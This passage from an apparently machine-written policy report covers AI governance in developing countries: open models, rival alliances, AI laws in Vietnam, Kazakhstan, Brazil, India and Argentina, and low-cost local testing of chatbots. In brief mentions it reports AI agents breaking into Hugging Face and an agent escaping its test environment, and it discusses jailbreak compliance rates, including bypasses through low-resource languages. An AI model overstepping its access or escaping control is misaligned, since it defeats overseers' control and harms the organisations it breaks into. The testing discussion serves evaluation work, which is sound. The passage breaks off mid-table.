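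The saving comes with extra work. The developer of a closed model normally filters requests, watches for abuse and repairs faults for all its customers. Whoever runs a downloaded model has to do these jobs and retest the model after adapting it, because training on new data can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless. The tax office's $216,000 would pay for five testers at $40,000 each, but an office that has just cut its costs may well not hire them.

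Some of the models also start with weak safeguards. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The agency belongs to a government that is competing with China, and DeepSeek has since released newer models, so the exact figures are a poor guide to what a ministry would download today, but they are still a good reason to test a model before using it.

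Open models are an inexpensive thing for China to offer other countries, because the companies have already paid to train them and each extra user costs the developer nothing. WAICO's support for an open-source ecosystem lets the Chinese government take some credit for these models. The supply isn't guaranteed, because a Chinese company can keep its next model closed or Beijing can tell it to. China's partners could keep using the models they already have, but those would gradually fall behind.

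A downloaded model, like a regional GPU pool, still leaves its users dependent on the United States if the chips are American. A Tanzanian ministry that runs a Chinese model on American hardware depends on both countries, but less on each than it would on a single country that supplied both. This is probably the best arrangement available to a country that makes neither models nor chips.

### Do governments pick a side?

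If governments had to choose, few would belong to groups with conflicting aims. The table covers seven governments. The Pax Silica column shows which had joined by the end of February 2026, and the last column shows which signed the Finland–Norway Call at its launch.

| Government | BRICS | WAICO | Pax Silica | New Delhi declaration | Finland–Norway Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
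| Ethiopia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| India | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Partner | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | Yes | Not named | No | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Not named | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All seven governments in the table took part in at least two of the five declarations and groups, and the Emirates took part in four. But none is known to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica, the two groups that great powers lead and use to organise their technology partners. None of WAICO's 24 identified members is known to belong to Pax Silica either. Governments therefore do not pick a side when they join declarations and broad groups, though they may do so to some extent with these two. Some of this lack of overlap has simpler causes. Pax Silica looks for countries with money, chips or factories, so Togo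 and Laos may never have been invited.

India is the clearest example of a country that leans toward the United States but keeps its options open. It belongs to Pax Silica and stayed away from Shanghai, yet it got both China and the United States to endorse its summit declaration, and it chaired BRICS in 2026. In January 2025 its information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's model on Indian servers. The government had banned TikTok, but it could accept this model because it would control the servers and the data, which it couldn't do with a Chinese app. India's alignment with Washington is therefore mostly about supply chains, and it hasn't led India to sign the calls for control of frontier models that many American allies support.

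Kazakhstan, which lies between Russia and China, started from China's side. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO had the potential to become a leading institution shaping global AI, Xinhua reports. Two months later he signed the Finland–Norway Call, an appeal for UN members to explore creating an institution for standards and verification. The two positions are compatible, since WAICO has announced no plans to verify anything, but signing the Call suggests that he doesn't expect WAICO to be enough on its own. In November 2025, Kazakhstan also announced a deal for up to $2 billion of Nvidia chips. It has cooperated with China on governance, Europeans on safety and an American company on hardware, and so far none of them seems to have made it stop working with the others.

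That could change with hardware. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the remarks within about a day. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips anywhere could break American export rules. The Emirates had already faced similar pressure. Their main AI company, G42, agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Emirates stayed in BRICS, and the US government doesn't seem to have asked them to leave.

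## National and regional rules

The rules that companies must obey usually come from a country's own parliament and ministries, whichever groups its government joins. In late 2026, Vietnam and Kazakhstan had AI laws in force, Brazil's Senate had passed a bill, India relied on voluntary guidelines, and Argentina's government had promised not to regulate AI in advance. Neither Vietnam's law nor Kazakhstan's sets special duties for frontier models. In September, leaders or ministers of Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates asked for mandatory testing of such models before release, but none of these countries is known to have a law that requires it.

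### Five governments compared

*AI and the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a South Centre research paper, recommends that developing countries use a "smart mix" of rules. Broad laws would cover risks that arise everywhere, sectoral rules would cover high-impact industries, and governments would adjust both as they learn what works. The five governments differ mostly in how much of this mix they have made compulsory.

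In the table, a conformity assessment is a check that a system meets the legal requirements, and a sandbox is a supervised trial during which the regulator can relax some rules.

| | Vietnam | Kazakhstan | Brazil | India | Argentina |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law in force since 1 March 2026 | Law in force since 18 January 2026 | Bill 2338/2023; the Senate passed it in December 2024, and Congress was still discussing it in February 2026 | Voluntary guidelines of November 2025 | No AI law; policy of not regulating in advance |
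| Who is bound | Developers, providers, deployers and users in Vietnam, including foreign ones | Owners and holders of AI systems; users have lighter duties | Developers, distributors and deployers | Nobody, beyond existing law | Nobody, beyond existing law |
| Risk classes | High, medium, low; the provider classifies | High, medium, minimal; the owner classifies | Excessive (banned), high, other | None with legal force | None |
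| General-purpose models | No special duties | No special duties | Special duties, with more for systemic risk | Voluntary principles only | None |
| Testing before use | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | No express duty | Tests for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Voluntary | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours or five working days | No express duty | Required for serious incidents; regulator sets the deadline | Voluntary | None |
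| Penalties | Left to the government; damages through the courts | Left to other laws | Up to 2% of revenue in Brazil, with a ceiling of R$50 million per breach | None of their own | None specific to AI |
| Room for innovation | Sandbox, exempt uses, help for small firms | State platform for time-limited trials | Sandbox, research exemption, lighter rules for small firms | Sandboxes; possible changes to copyright | Promised tax benefits and limited liability |

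### Vietnam: a binding law with a short list

Vietnam's law is the most detailed of those in force. Nearly 91% of 434 lawmakers voted for it on 10 December 2025, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties*. VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the law's drafters took safeguards for high-risk systems from the European Union and South Korea, and ideas for promoting the industry from Japan.

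Suppose a foreign company wants to sell Vietnamese schools a system that marks exams and ranks pupils. Under the law, published in English by the government as *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the company itself must classify the system and prepare a file on its purpose, users, main input data and risk controls. Because the system is high-risk, it also needs a conformity assessment, and the company needs a legal contact in Vietnam. For some high-risk systems, an outside body must do the assessment, and a foreign provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative in Vietnam. For the rest, the provider can do the assessment itself.

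The company then notifies the science ministry through an online portal, which opened on 28 August 2026, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) in the government newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ. The portal automatically issues an identification code, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). No official has to approve the file first. This makes the system cheap for the ministry to run and quick for companies, but the ministry may not find a false declaration until it inspects or something goes wrong.

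Vietnam's prime minister decides which systems count as high-risk. His list took effect on 15 August and has 46 entries, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026). Transport has 31 of them, ethnic and religious affairs seven, education three, healthcare and banking two each, and judicial proceedings one. These numbers probably reflect how finely each ministry divided its field rather than how dangerous AI is in each sector.

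The healthcare systems that Rahmat Lim & Partners describe are surgical robots and other machines that treat patients without staff confirming each change. A chatbot that recommends an adult dose for a child doesn't fit this description. It would probably count as medium-risk because users might mistake it for a person, and its provider would then have to tell them that they were talking to a machine. The law wouldn't require anyone to test its medical advice in Vietnamese or Hmong.

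Even listed systems have not yet had to meet the requirements. Those already in use on 15 August have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health, education and finance. Systems that go into use in the six months after 15 August also have until 1 March 2027. The exam-marking company could therefore start selling in December 2026 and complete its assessment afterwards, although the law describes the assessment as a condition of use.

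Incident reporting covers every AI system, whatever its risk class, and will probably do more for safety. If the chatbot's advice seriously harmed a child, the provider and the hospital would each have to send a first report within 72 hours in an urgent case, or within five working days otherwise. They would also have to keep the relevant logs and send a fuller report within 15 days. The authorities can order the provider to suspend or recall the system. None of this requires a laboratory, so a much poorer country could copy it.

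The law's reach over frontier developers is weaker. It applies to foreign organisations that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, but if an agent under test in California broke into a hospital's records in Hanoi, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the developer could argue that its test was not an activity in Vietnam. The law also does not require providers to disclose source code, detailed algorithms or parameters when they account for their systems to the authorities, so Vietnamese officials would struggle to inspect a model's internals even if they had the skills.

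Vietnam considered going further. Dinh (2025), in *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*, reports that the draft of November 2025 reduced the duties for general-purpose models and dropped requirements for foreign providers to register and to store data locally. The final law has no special duties for such models and mentions them only as something the state should help to develop.

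Lawmakers also removed the heaviest fines. Under an earlier draft, repeat offenders could have paid up to 2% of their global revenue, according to VietNamNet. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be up to $400 million. The final law lets the government set the fines. A decree of November 2026 sets a maximum of 200 million dong (about $8,000) for organisations that break digital technology industry rules, according to *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, 2026).

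It is unclear whether this decree covers the AI law. The fines described in Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Amendes jusqu'à 200 millions de dôngs dans le secteur des technologies numériques* (2026) are for acts such as obstructing research, supporting illegal activity and cheating to get subsidies for AI data centres, but not for failing to test a system or report an incident. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the AI law replaced the general AI provisions of the older law on the digital technology industry, which suggests that the AI law needs its own decree on fines. Le Courrier du Vietnam says the November decree takes effect on 22 November, while Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Decree 401* (2026) says 22 December.

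A suspension or a claim for damages would affect a large foreign company far more than a fine of $8,000. If somebody suffers harm from a high-risk system that everyone used correctly, the deployer must compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the provider or developer. This helps the victim, who can sue a hospital in Hanoi instead of a company in San Francisco. The hospital is left with the harder lawsuit against the company, and whether it wins may depend on a contract that the company wrote.

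To support innovation, the law requires the state to help small firms pay for conformity assessments and to give them free template documents and self-assessment tools. A firm that tests its product in a sandbox can use the results to have its assessment recognised or its duties reduced. Internal systems, office tools and many creative uses can fall outside the higher risk classes. These measures address the complaint that compliance costs favour big companies, since a start-up in Da Nang would pay less than its share, but how well they work depends on the budget.

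### Kazakhstan: risk as the danger of a breakdown

President Tokayev signed Kazakhstan's AI law on 17 November 2025, and it came into force two months later, EY (2025) reports. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an unofficial translation on the state's legal database, lists developing AI and encouraging its use as the law's aims. Its objectives include security and attracting investment. In the same spirit, Kazakhstan's prime minister pitched the law to foreign partners in New Delhi, along with cheap computing power and mass training, according to Digital Watch.

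The owner of an AI system decides its risk class by considering what would follow from its "disruption or termination". A system is high-risk if a breakdown could cause an emergency or serious damage to the economy, infrastructure or human life. This test works well for a system that balances an electricity grid but badly for a medical chatbot, where the danger is that it runs smoothly and gives the wrong dose. If the chatbot went offline, patients could telephone the clinic. A regulator might stretch "disruption" to include bad answers, but an owner who wanted a low classification could reasonably argue for one.

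Owners must identify a system's known and foreseeable risks, consider how people might misuse it, take measures against those risks and update the analysis at least once a year. If a system turns out to be capable of something the law bans, they must act immediately to limit the damage, shutting the system down if necessary. The banned functions include manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities and reading their emotions without consent, with some exceptions.

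An owner could hardly do all this well without testing, but the law doesn't specify a test, a standard or an outside evaluator. It also doesn't expressly require incident reporting. It requires audits only for owners who want their systems on a government list of trusted high-risk systems, and AIPPI's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law* describes these lists as voluntary. The auditor checks the legality and quality of the training data and looks for banned functions. The audit doesn't cover dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a virus, unless another law prohibits what the system produces.

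Kazakhstan's law also classifies AI systems by autonomy, which bears directly on loss of control. The top class covers systems whose decisions a person can't correct or cancel, but the law leaves special rules for building and running them to other laws. An agent that escaped its test environment might well belong in this class, although its developer would have designed it to be controllable and classified it that way. The law's definition of an AI model creates a further doubt because, in translation, it refers to software that performs "specialized tasks", which doesn't easily describe a model that writes poems, code and legal advice.

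The penalties also appear in other legislation. Tokayev signed a companion law amending several existing acts on the same day, according to Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*. The state offers developers a national platform with computing power and data, where they can build and test systems for a limited time.

### Brazil's bill and general-purpose models

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 is the only one of the five texts with compulsory duties for general-purpose models. Under the version the Senate passed on 10 December 2024, developers must assess a model's likely risks in advance, including "systemic" risk, which the bill defines as the potential for significant harm to fundamental rights. If a model has systemic risk, the developer must test it for foreseeable dangers before release, reduce them and document those that remain.

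This is fairly close to what the Finland–Norway Call proposes. The main difference is that the developer does the tests, while the Call also proposes independent evaluators. Brazil's senators were initially concerned with rights more than with catastrophe, but a regulator could apply the same clause to a model that helped somebody make a biological weapon, because it would threaten the right to life.

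Brazil's AI bill requires high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants or assisting medical diagnosis, to undergo tests and an assessment of their effects on people's rights. Developers and deployers would have to report serious security incidents. The data protection authority would coordinate the other regulators, so Brazil would not have to build a new AI agency. The bill exempts private use, defence, and research done before a product reaches the market. Before the vote, senators removed social networks' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list after strong resistance from technology companies and the political right.

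The maximum fine is 2% of a company's annual revenue in Brazil or R$50 million (about $9 million), whichever is lower. For companies that earn more than R$2.5 billion a year there, the maximum fine therefore becomes a smaller share of revenue as they grow. The regulator could also suspend a system, which a company with millions of Brazilian users would fear more.

In New Delhi in February 2026, President Lula said that Brazil's Congress was discussing the AI framework together with a policy to attract investment in data centres, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He also said that control of algorithms and digital infrastructure by a few was domination, not innovation. Investors, at least, see the two plans as conflicting, which may help explain why the lower house had spent more than a year on a bill the Senate had already passed. Disputes over paying authors for the use of their work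 in AI training were another obstacle.

### India's advisory of March 2024 and its reversal

India briefly had the strictest rule of all. On 1 March 2024, its information technology ministry issued an advisory requiring online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model. Platforms also had to label such models as fallible and use a pop-up or similar device to make sure users understood this. They had to prevent bias, discrimination and threats to election integrity, mark synthetic content so that people could trace it, and report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

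The advisory followed a dispute in February over an answer Google's Gemini gave about whether Prime Minister Modi was a fascist. The junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said the answer broke Indian law. A general election was due to begin in April. The advisory therefore reflected both a real safety concern about the release of models without proper testing and the government's interest in what voters read about its leader in chatbot answers.

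Founders and investors objected within days. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Martin Casado of the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called it a travesty. Pratik Desai, whose company KissanAI was training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases, said it was demotivating after four years of work on AI for Indian farmers. His complaint was the strongest, because his product was the kind of AI for development that India's government says it wants.

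Lawyers raised a different objection, that the ministry had no clear power under the existing information technology law to require permission before a product's release. The advisory also did not define "unreliable" or set out a test, an application procedure or a deadline for a decision. Every large language model makes mistakes, so an official could have demanded permission for any of them or refused it for any reason.

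On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote that the requirement was meant for large platforms and would not apply to start-ups, a distinction the advisory didn't make. On 15 March, two weeks after issuing the advisory, the ministry replaced it. The new version no longer required platforms to get permission before releasing models or to submit a report within 15 days. Platforms still had to label unreliable models, warn users and make synthetic content traceable.

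The episode is better evidence against vague rules than against testing rules, though opponents of AI regulation can cite it as proof that testing rules don't work in a country that wants start-ups. If the ministry had required a defined test for models above a high level of capability, KissanAI would have had nothing to do and Google would have known what to submit. The episode probably still made Indian officials more cautious about binding rules, since they had seen how quickly a badly drafted one could turn the industry against them.

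The guidelines that the ministry released on 5 November 2025 take the opposite approach. LatestLY reports that their seven principles include "Innovation over Restraint", trust, fairness and putting people first. The ministry combines new institutions, voluntary measures and technical tools, according to AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025). The same law firm reports in *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* that S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, said the government had consciously avoided prescriptive regulation "at this stage", which leaves room for a law later.

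India's guidelines encourage companies that find a serious fault to report it to a planned national database of AI incidents, but set no penalty for failing to do so. EY's *AI governance guidelines* notes that they also raise the possibility of amending copyright law so that developers can train on more material. Existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime still apply, and since February 2026 binding rules have required platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video.

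An article in The Wire objects that the guidelines create no enforceable duties even when the state uses AI in welfare, policing and public digital systems. This is a stronger criticism than the usual one about frontier developers, because a state that cuts off a widow's food ration over a faulty algorithm can't blame its lack of influence over companies in California. A duty to test such systems would also cost Indian start-ups very little.

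### Argentina and the case for waiting

Argentina has little AI-specific regulation. President Milei promised at the UN not to regulate AI in advance, so companies remain under general law, including a data protection statute from 2000 and consumer law. The previous government issued voluntary recommendations on trustworthy AI in 2023.

Waiting to regulate AI is defensible if companies have to pay for the damage they cause. Lawmakers don't know which harms will matter in three years, courts can deal with real injuries when they happen, and a company that expects to pay damages has a reason to test its product even if no statute requires it. The limited liability that Milei has promised would weaken this incentive, which is supposed to replace regulation.

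India's and Argentina's policies look alike in the table because neither requires anyone to test a model, but they differ in what happens after an accident. India plans to collect reports and has assigned institutions to study them, so it may notice if the same fault appears in three states. In Argentina, Milei's policy gives no one that job, so the government would probably learn of a pattern from newspapers or lawsuits.

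### Regional texts

None of the main texts on AI from regional organisations binds companies. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, makes reducing risks one of five areas of work, alongside benefits, skills, investment and cooperation. It encourages members to assess risks and adopt safety standards. Its first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up national strategies and institutions, and safety standards would come only after that. Kenya published a strategy in March 2025, but the African Union can't compel other members to do the same.

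The Africa Declaration, made in Kigali in April 2025, supports safe and ethical AI in general terms. It is much more specific about talent, data, computing power and a $60 billion fund, though the fund's backers still have to raise the money. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, has since set up an AI council.

ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian countries, published a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI a year later. The guide is for companies as well as governments. Its principles include security and safety, and the extension recommends testing and incident reporting. All of it is voluntary, and companies can follow it without telling anyone, so there is no reliable way to know how many do. Member countries can treat the guide as a minimum and legislate beyond it, as Vietnam has done.

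Latin American and Caribbean ministers issued declarations in Santiago in October 2023, Cartagena in August 2024 and Montevideo in October 2024. The declarations deal mainly with ethics, human rights, bias and regional cooperation, and hardly at all with frontier models. In Montevideo, the ministers also agreed on a plan for joint work. Individual countries have set the binding rules. Peru passed an AI law in 2023 and issued detailed regulations in 2025, while Argentina took the opposite approach.

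These texts are probably most useful as a shared vocabulary. If Vietnam and Indonesia both described incidents in the terms of the ASEAN guide and exchanged their reports, a hospital in Jakarta could learn from an accident in Hanoi.

### Do the September promises match the law?

The table shows the most relevant general rules in five of the countries that signed the Finland–Norway Call.

| Government | Most relevant rule | Does it require tests of frontier models before release? |
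|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | AI law of 2025: owners must manage risks throughout a system's life | Not expressly |
| Kenya | Data Protection Act of 2019: an impact assessment before high-risk use of personal data | No |
| South Africa | Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013: limits on fully automated decisions about people | No |
| Türkiye | Personal data law of 2016: a right to object to harmful results of automated analysis | No |
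| United Arab Emirates | AI charter of 2024, which is voluntary; separate data protection laws | No |

Kazakhstan comes closest to requiring an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a system is used, since an owner has to consider foreseeable misuse. Kenya requires an assessment in advance, but it covers what a company does with people's data, so a model could pass and still give instructions for culturing a pathogen. South Africa's and Türkiye's rules apply once a system is in use and protect people from particular decisions, such as an automatic refusal of a loan.

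Some of these governments already require tests before sale in narrower fields. Türkiye, for example, follows the European Union's medical device rules because of its customs union with the bloc, so companies must have diagnostic software assessed before they sell it. A general chatbot doesn't need this assessment if its developer doesn't market it as a medical product, even if many users ask it about their symptoms.

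This evidence doesn't justify calling the September signatures empty, because the Call doesn't ask its signers to legislate and less than three months have passed. Vietnam's law took effect in March, but the list of high-risk systems came out only in July, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Promulgating the List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems* (2026). Governments also have a good practical reason to hesitate, since a test that only Kenya required might delay new models there without making an escaped agent any less likely.

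But the gap still shows how the signers understood their promise. Kazakhstan had finished an AI law with voluntary audits ten months before its president signed the Call. The Emirates has the money, the officials and some developers of its own, so lack of capacity doesn't explain why it has no testing law. Both governments seem to have wanted others to impose testing on the leading laboratories.

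Vietnam, Brazil and China did not sign the Call at its launch, yet they have adopted or proposed stricter rules than some governments that did. Vietnam requires assessments of some systems and prompt incident reports from everyone, and Brazil's bill would require tests of the most powerful models. China makes companies pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, although much of that assessment concerns politically forbidden content.

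A country with three AI officials could close part of the gap without running any tests itself. It could require developers to file the results of tests they have already done elsewhere, with a summary of what the testers looked for and which languages they used. Vietnam offers a partial model, since its decree accepts equivalent international documentation and its law encourages the recognition of foreign assessments. Kazakhstan would need an even smaller change, because its parliament could make the existing audit compulsory for high-risk systems and extend it to cover dangerous abilities.

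## Testing AI systems in local conditions

Even when the law accepts a foreign developer's test results, a ministry still has to find out whether the product works for its own citizens. IDinsight's *Governing AI takeaways from the 2026 AI for Good Global Summit* (2026) reports that government officials at meetings in Geneva in July 2026 repeatedly said they had no dependable way to evaluate the AI systems they were dealing with. For an everyday use such as health advice, a ministry could run a basic test for a few thousand dollars, provided it had native speakers who knew the subject. Tests for dangerous abilities are much harder because they need special access to the model and skills that few governments have.

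### Writing the questions and the scoring guide

A test should start from one specific use, because a model that summarises court judgments well can still give dangerous advice in a maternity ward. If Malawi's health ministry were considering a chatbot to answer pregnant women's questions in Chichewa, officials and midwives would first list the mistakes that could kill someone, such as failing to recognise an emergency.

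Midwives would then write questions in the words their patients use. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example that Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave at an event in New Delhi in February 2026. In some local languages, the phrase for a woman whose waters have broken literally means that she has "thrown away water". A model that takes the phrase literally could fail to give her useful advice when she needs to get to a clinic.

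Translating an existing English test is cheaper, but it produces questions that nobody local would ask. In early 2025, government institutes from eight countries and the European Union tested two models in ten languages, mostly with translated questions. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe one in Telugu, a language of southern India, about whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. Ready-made medical tests have gaps too. Kenyan researchers criticised OpenAI's HealthBench for neglecting tropical diseases and relying on Western clinical assumptions, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

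The scoring guide specifies what an acceptable answer to each question must contain and what makes an answer unsafe. For the woman whose waters have broken, an answer passes if it tells her to go to a clinic now and fails if it suggests waiting. The guide must also specify the country, because the right answer may depend on local law or medical practice. Canadian testers in the 2025 exercise found that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for anything harmful, because the poem's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016.

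The number of test questions limits what the ministry can conclude. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to 1% of questions, a test of 100 questions has a 37% chance of finding none (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.37). With 300 questions, the chance falls to 5%. As a rule of thumb, if *n* questions produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. A perfect score on 500 questions therefore allows for a failure rate of up to 0.6%, or 600 dangerous answers a year if women ask 100,000 questions. These estimates hold only if the test questions resemble the ones women will ask.

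### Getting access and running the test

The ministry should test the finished product as well as the model inside it, because the vendor's instructions and search tools change the answers. Asking 500 questions three times each in both Chichewa and English would produce 3,000 answers. The ministry can compare the answers in the two languages to tell whether a fault comes from the language or from the model's medical knowledge. It should repeat each question because a model may answer differently each time.

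Running the test costs very little. At 1,000 tokens per question and answer and $10 per million tokens, the 3,000 answers would cost $30. Models often break text in languages such as Chichewa into more tokens than English text, but even three times as many tokens would cost only $90.

Continued access is a bigger problem than price. Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that all of them ran on time-limited resources. One team, which translated three tests into 17 African languages, had to combine five short-term sources of money and computing credits. When credits run out, researchers have to apply again. None of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish, so a team that finds something embarrassing about a model could worry about its next application, even if the company has never threatened anyone.

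A ministry can avoid some of this by paying for access or requiring it in the purchase contract. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, sees public procurement as a way for countries in the Global South to shape the market. Malawi could require the vendor to provide a test account throughout the contract and to announce each change of model.

None of the twelve projects had documented access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a closed one. Testers can judge maternity advice from a model's answers without such access. But access matters a great deal when testing for dangerous abilities, because a government that can test only after release finds problems when people can already exploit them.

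### Grading the answers

Grading is the largest expense. If two midwives each spend three minutes on each of the 3,000 answers, grading will take 300 hours in total. Writing the questions might take another 125 hours. At $5 an hour, the whole test would cost about $2,200, nearly all of it wages. Malawi is short of midwives, so the time taken away from patients matters more than the money.

Using an AI model to grade answers can understate how often a system fails. In the 2025 exercise, Japan's institute compared an automated grader with human graders on 400 answers from each of the two models. People judged 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the automated grader caught 41 of them. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30. The automated grader alone would have given failure rates of about 10% and 3%, compared with 20% and 7.5% from the human graders. However, it never marked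 a good Japanese answer as unacceptable, so its failing marks were reliable.

Kenya's testers found that the automated grader made errors in both directions in Kiswahili. It marked some safe answers as unsafe and failed to recognise a refusal that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). A correction that works for Japanese therefore may not work for Kiswahili. Across the exercise, disagreements were most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful details.

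A shortage of data in a language can't be the only reason people and automated graders disagree. In the first exercise, they disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), which has plenty of data, followed by Telugu (15.0%). Kiswahili wasn't among the six languages where they disagreed in more than 5% of cases. But in a second exercise in July 2025, which tested AI agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on the grading model, and Adan and colleagues note that it was generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Newer graders may do better, but a ministry can find out only by having people mark a few hundred answers first and comparing their marks with the grader's.

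Human reviewers make mistakes too. Korean reviewers often disagreed about borderline answers, and sometimes the same reviewer changed their mind on a second reading. Having two reviewers grade each answer, with a third to settle disputes, would catch many of these mistakes.

### Acting on the result

The ministry should set a pass mark before it sees the answers, or it will be tempted to accept whatever score the chatbot gets. If the chatbot fails, the ministry can refuse to buy it, ask the vendor to fix it before a second test, or restrict it to clinic staff who can recognise a bad answer. The ministry could also have the chatbot direct anyone who mentions bleeding or pain to a telephone line.

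Local testing can keep an unsafe system out of use only if someone has the authority to reject it. At the New Delhi event, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that "there is no penalty of not being safe". If a minister has already announced a chatbot, officials may well ignore the testers' report.

Results also go out of date when the vendor changes the model. A full test every month would take 3,600 hours of grading a year, about the work of two full-time midwives. It would be less work to repeat the 50 most dangerous questions after every change and the whole test once a year. The ministry should keep some questions secret, since a developer that has seen them can train a model to answer them without making it safer in general.

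Neighbouring countries could save money by accepting each other's test results. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), discusses what it would take for a test in Nairobi to count as much in New York: common measures of quality, consistent definitions and tests that others can reproduce. Zambia, where many people also speak Chichewa (under the name Nyanja), could reuse most of Malawi's questions, though it would have to check the scoring guide against its own medical guidelines.

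### How much less safe are models in other languages?

Early studies found that models' safeguards were much weaker in languages with little training data. In 2023, researchers translated harmful requests into such languages and raised the share that got past one widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on language and safety, reports this result and a 2024 finding that prompts in these languages were about three times as likely as prompts in well-resourced ones to produce harmful content. Developers have since trained their models on safety in many more languages, so these figures don't show how the best models of 2026 perform.

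The gaps in the 2025 exercise were much smaller. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, but did not say which results belonged to which model. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10–15% of English, and the gap for French was about 1%. English did worse than several other languages on privacy.

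Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points in a single category. A Kenyan buyer could therefore gain more from choosing the right model than from waiting for all models to improve in Kiswahili. The institutes ran most of the tests only once and had few graders per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

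Two studies comparing AI safety across languages found different results. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test of harmful requests on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, collecting 81,900 answers in ten languages. For the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between well-resourced languages and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was within 1%. But *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a larger gap in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The model gave unsafe answers to none of 75 harmful requests in English, but to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog.

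The second study is weaker because a machine translated the requests, another machine graded the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba labels. Its sample was also small. By the rule of thumb above, 75 clean answers in English still allow for a failure rate of up to 4%. Yet its result fits with the first study if the gap has mostly closed in the leading companies' models but not in small, older ones. Poorer countries are more likely to use small, older models, because a clinic can run one on a cheap computer. The study also shows that a test needs little equipment, since the whole process took about two hours on a consumer machine.

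Both studies measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, but not whether it gives good advice. Kenya's testers found more errors in Kiswahili answers than in English ones, including invented facts, repetition of the question and switches to English. When asked what to do after somebody had hacked an online tax account, the model explained how to view the account's transactions.

The UN Scientific Panel's brief on capacity building, published on 22 November 2026, covers both kinds of failure. According to UNIN's summary, test sets developed with native speakers let countries check how systems work in their own languages and conditions. The Panel counts the ability to evaluate and govern AI as part of a country's AI capacity, together with expertise, data and institutions, so a government that counts only its chips and training courses would overlook that ability.

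### Kenya and the international network

The United States founded an international network of government AI safety institutes in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya is the only emerging economy among its ten members. The members have published a list of agreed practices and open questions on automated testing, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

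The network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues counted how often each member led an exercise, ran the models, or designed tasks and methods.

| Part played | Members | Who designed tasks or methods |
|---|---|---|
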